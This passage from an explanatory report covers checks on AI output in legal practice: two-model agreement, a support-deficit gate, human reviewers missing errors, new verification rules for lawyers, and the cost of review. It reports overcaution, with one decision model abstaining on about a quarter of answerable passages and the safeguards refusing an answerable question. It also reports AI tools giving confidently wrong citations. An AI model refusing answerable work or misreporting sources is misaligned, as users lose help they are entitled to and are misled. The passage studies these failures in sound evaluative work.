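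Demir also tested four "decision models", a new type of system that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of them, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30.1% of the passages where the correct one was missing. But it abstained on 26.2% of the passages where the correct holding was available, while no general-purpose model abstained on more than 8% of them.

Using two models together worked better. Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if the decision model pplx-decider chose the same option, and otherwise sent the passage to a person. These results cover the 3,720 passages Demir did not use for tuning.

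| | Gemini alone | Gemini, if pplx-decider agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome | 78.5% | 78.0% |
| Wrong citation | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Unnecessary review | 3.0% | 12.7% |

The second model halved the wrong citations and added about 1% to the computing cost, but it also led to more unnecessary reviews. Per 100 passages, Gemini alone produced 18.4 wrong citations and 3.0 unnecessary reviews, while the pair produced 9.4 and 12.7. The pair is therefore better if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review. When a wrong citation was treated as 10 times as bad, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half the passages to a person and reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less.

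The 12.7% figure understates how much work people would have to do, because it leaves out passages where the correct holding really was missing. Someone would have to find the right authority for those too, which brings the total to at least a third of all passages. Real searches may fail less often than in this test, where Demir removed the right answer from 31% of the passages.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a different safeguard, a "gate" that blocks poorly supported answers. It calculates a support deficit S:

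S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

A is the share of three repeated answers that agree. P measures how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded. C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks the answer if S is above 0.55.

The test had 50 questions, only ten of which the model should have answered. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini.

| Safeguard | Hallucinated, of 50 questions | Refused, of 10 answerable questions |
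|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 0 |
| Instruction to abstain if the evidence is insufficient | 0% | 1 |
| Gate | 20% | 0 |
| Both | 0% | 1 |

The gate failed mainly when two sources contradicted each other. The model picked one source and consistently gave that source's answer, so the answer looked well supported. For example, an answer with A = 0.67, P = 0.46 and C = 0.26 has S = 0.54 and passes.

Adding the gate to the instruction made no difference for GPT-4o-mini, but it helped with the older GPT-3.5, which often ignored the instruction. In a separate test of 100 questions without supporting text, GPT-3.5 abstained on 62 with the instruction alone and on all 100 with the gate added.

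These safeguards refused one of the ten answerable questions. With so few questions, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Overall accuracy with both safeguards was 96–98%, but a system that refused every question would have scored 80%.

### How often people miss errors

The remaining checks depend on people, and there is little evidence on how many errors they catch in AI-assisted legal work. Williams argues that relying on a tool appropriately means accepting its correct output and rejecting its incorrect output, and that researchers can measure how often people do each. Researchers have done this for decades in cockpits, control rooms and clinics, but existing studies of legal AI measure how often tools fail and don't measure how often users notice the failures.

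The closest evidence comes from people who labelled AI outputs for research. A second review of outputs from the RAGTruth collection suggests that the original annotators may have found only about a tenth of the errors, although stricter labelling in that review may explain part of the difference.

These annotators had the source text in front of them, and their only task was to find errors. A lawyer or doctor who is mainly trying to finish a piece of work may do worse. Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which lawyers said they hadn't checked citations carefully because they lacked time.

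Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can make review less effective. Williams quotes a witness at a New York hearing on AI and access to justice, who warned that AI tools are "confidently wrong" and "seen as more reliable". Citations could worsen this bias, because a sentence followed by a source looks as if someone has already checked it.

Tools that help reviewers may also encourage them to trust the output too much. Farzi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust in summaries and reduced the time they spent editing. This helps if the summaries are accurate, but it could be harmful if they contain errors the experts would otherwise have found.

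Adding a software check before human review can fail to reduce errors if the reviewer becomes less careful. For example, if 20 of 100 answers contain an error, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors will miss 4. Software that removes 60% of the errors first leaves 8 for the reviewer, who will miss an average of 1.6 if they still catch 80%. But if the reviewer trusts the software and catches only half, they will miss 4, the same number as without the software.

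A written policy does not guarantee a careful review. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a law firm's policy required independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers filed documents containing hallucinations.

### What the rules require of lawyers

Professional rules increasingly require lawyers to verify AI output, but most leave open how much checking is enough.

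The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors in England and Wales. Its guidance *Effective supervision* (SRA, 2026), updated on 12 June, tells firms to ensure that AI-assisted work receives "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement". An authorised person must keep ultimate responsibility for the work. The guidance explains existing duties and does not create new ones. New Law Journal reports that the SRA received 42 reports of potential AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026.

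The guidance is more specific about supervising people. A supervisor may need some awareness of every file in high-risk work, but checking a small sample may be enough for routine, low-risk work. The sample should include work that the junior person did not ask the supervisor to check. In one of the SRA's fictional case studies, a firm gives wrong advice about leases for more than five years because it never updates a template and the supervising partner does not sample the outgoing advice.

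If a firm applied the same approach to AI output, a sample would find common errors but could easily miss rare ones. If 20% of answers contain an error, a random sample of 20 has a 99% chance of including at least one. If only 1% do, the chance is 18%.

California has stricter requirements for court filings under a law the governor approved on 30 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). Lawyers who use generative AI must take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct any errors, and must disclose its use to the court for all documents they submit. A responsible lawyer must have "personally verified" every citation in a court filing.

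*California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It quotes the law firm Holland & Knight, which notes that the duty covers every citation, including those from a colleague or an earlier brief. The firm says that reasonable verification may mean confirming that an authority exists, remains good law and supports the point. These steps would catch most of the citation errors in the table of checks, but not an authority that has been left out.

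The law also generally lets lawyers avoid sanctions under the section that contains the citation rule if they withdraw or correct the filing within 21 days of receiving notice.

The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add a comment to the rule on candor toward courts. Lawyers would have to verify that an authority exists and is accurate before citing it to a court, and ensure that it is not "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context".

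The State Bar of California narrowed a separate comment, on competence, during the consultation. Its first draft required lawyers to independently review and verify any output. The June version requires professional judgment about all inputs and outputs, but verification only of cited authorities. The State Bar's *Public Comment* page lists the amendments as open for comment until 12 January 2027, so they are not yet in force.

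New York's court system adopted a model rule in March 2026 that individual judges can choose to apply. Williams says that under the rule, anyone who files an AI-assisted document, including people without a lawyer, must review it carefully and ensure that it contains no fabricated material. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, also include a guideline on verifying AI-assisted work.

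The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) allows the amount of checking to vary with the tool and the task. Lawyers may check less if earlier testing of the tool gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". But a lawyer who checks 20 answers and finds no errors can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 14%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1% would take about 300 answers without an error. Williams adds that a test result may not hold for a different task or after the model changes.

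### When checking is worth its cost

The following example is invented. A firm receives 100 answers from an AI system, and 20 contain an error. A reviewer catches 80% of the errors, so 4 remain. In general:

errors remaining = answers × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If each review costs r and each missed error costs L on average, reviewing every answer is worthwhile when:

error rate × catch rate × L > r

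The table assumes that each review costs $20. The last column shows how much a missed error has to cost, on average, before review pays for itself.

| Answers with an error | Errors the reviewer catches | Errors remaining per 100 answers | Break-even cost of a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 4 | $125 |
| 20% | 50% | 10 | $200 |
| 5% | 80% | 1 | $500 |
| 5% | 50% | 2.5 | $800 |
| 1% | 80% | 0.2 | $2,500 |
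| 1% | 50% | 0.5 | $4,000 |

As a system improves, each review prevents fewer errors, so review makes sense only where errors have serious consequences. At an error rate of 1%, a firm might reasonably skip reviewing an internal reading list, but not drug doses or filing deadlines.

The result also depends on whose costs are counted. Suppose a bad citation leads to a $3,000 penalty, but courts notice only one in ten. The expected penalty per bad citation is $300, below the break-even cost at an error rate of 5%. A firm that considered only penalties might skip the review, even though a missed error could cause its client to lose the case.

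Some critics argue that checking can cancel the benefit of using AI. Williams calls this the "verification-value paradox", in which gains in efficiency create a greater need for manual checking, often leaving little net value. Suppose a legal memo takes six hours without AI and one hour with it. If the memo cites 12 cases and each takes 15 minutes to check, the lawyer spends three hours checking and saves two hours overall. If the lawyer also spends two hours searching for missing authorities, the saving disappears.

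The strength of this argument depends on the task. Checking a quotation takes far less time than finding it, but checking for omissions can take as long as doing the original research. Williams suggests that lawyers can divide up the work and use AI only for the parts where they can verify the output and know how reliable the tool is. Some of the checking would also be needed without AI. California's new law requires a lawyer to verify every citation in a filing, regardless of its source.

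Software can also direct reviewers to the answers most likely to be wrong. In the example with 20 errors in 100 answers, a reviewer who checks a random half would catch 8 errors on average and leave 12. If software selected a half containing 16 of the errors, the same reviewer would catch about 13 and leave 7. Demir's results suggest that disagreement between two models could help identify which answers to check, but Demir still expects lawyers to read every authority they cite. Partial checking saves time, but the lawyer who signs the filing remains responsible for any errors in the unchecked half.
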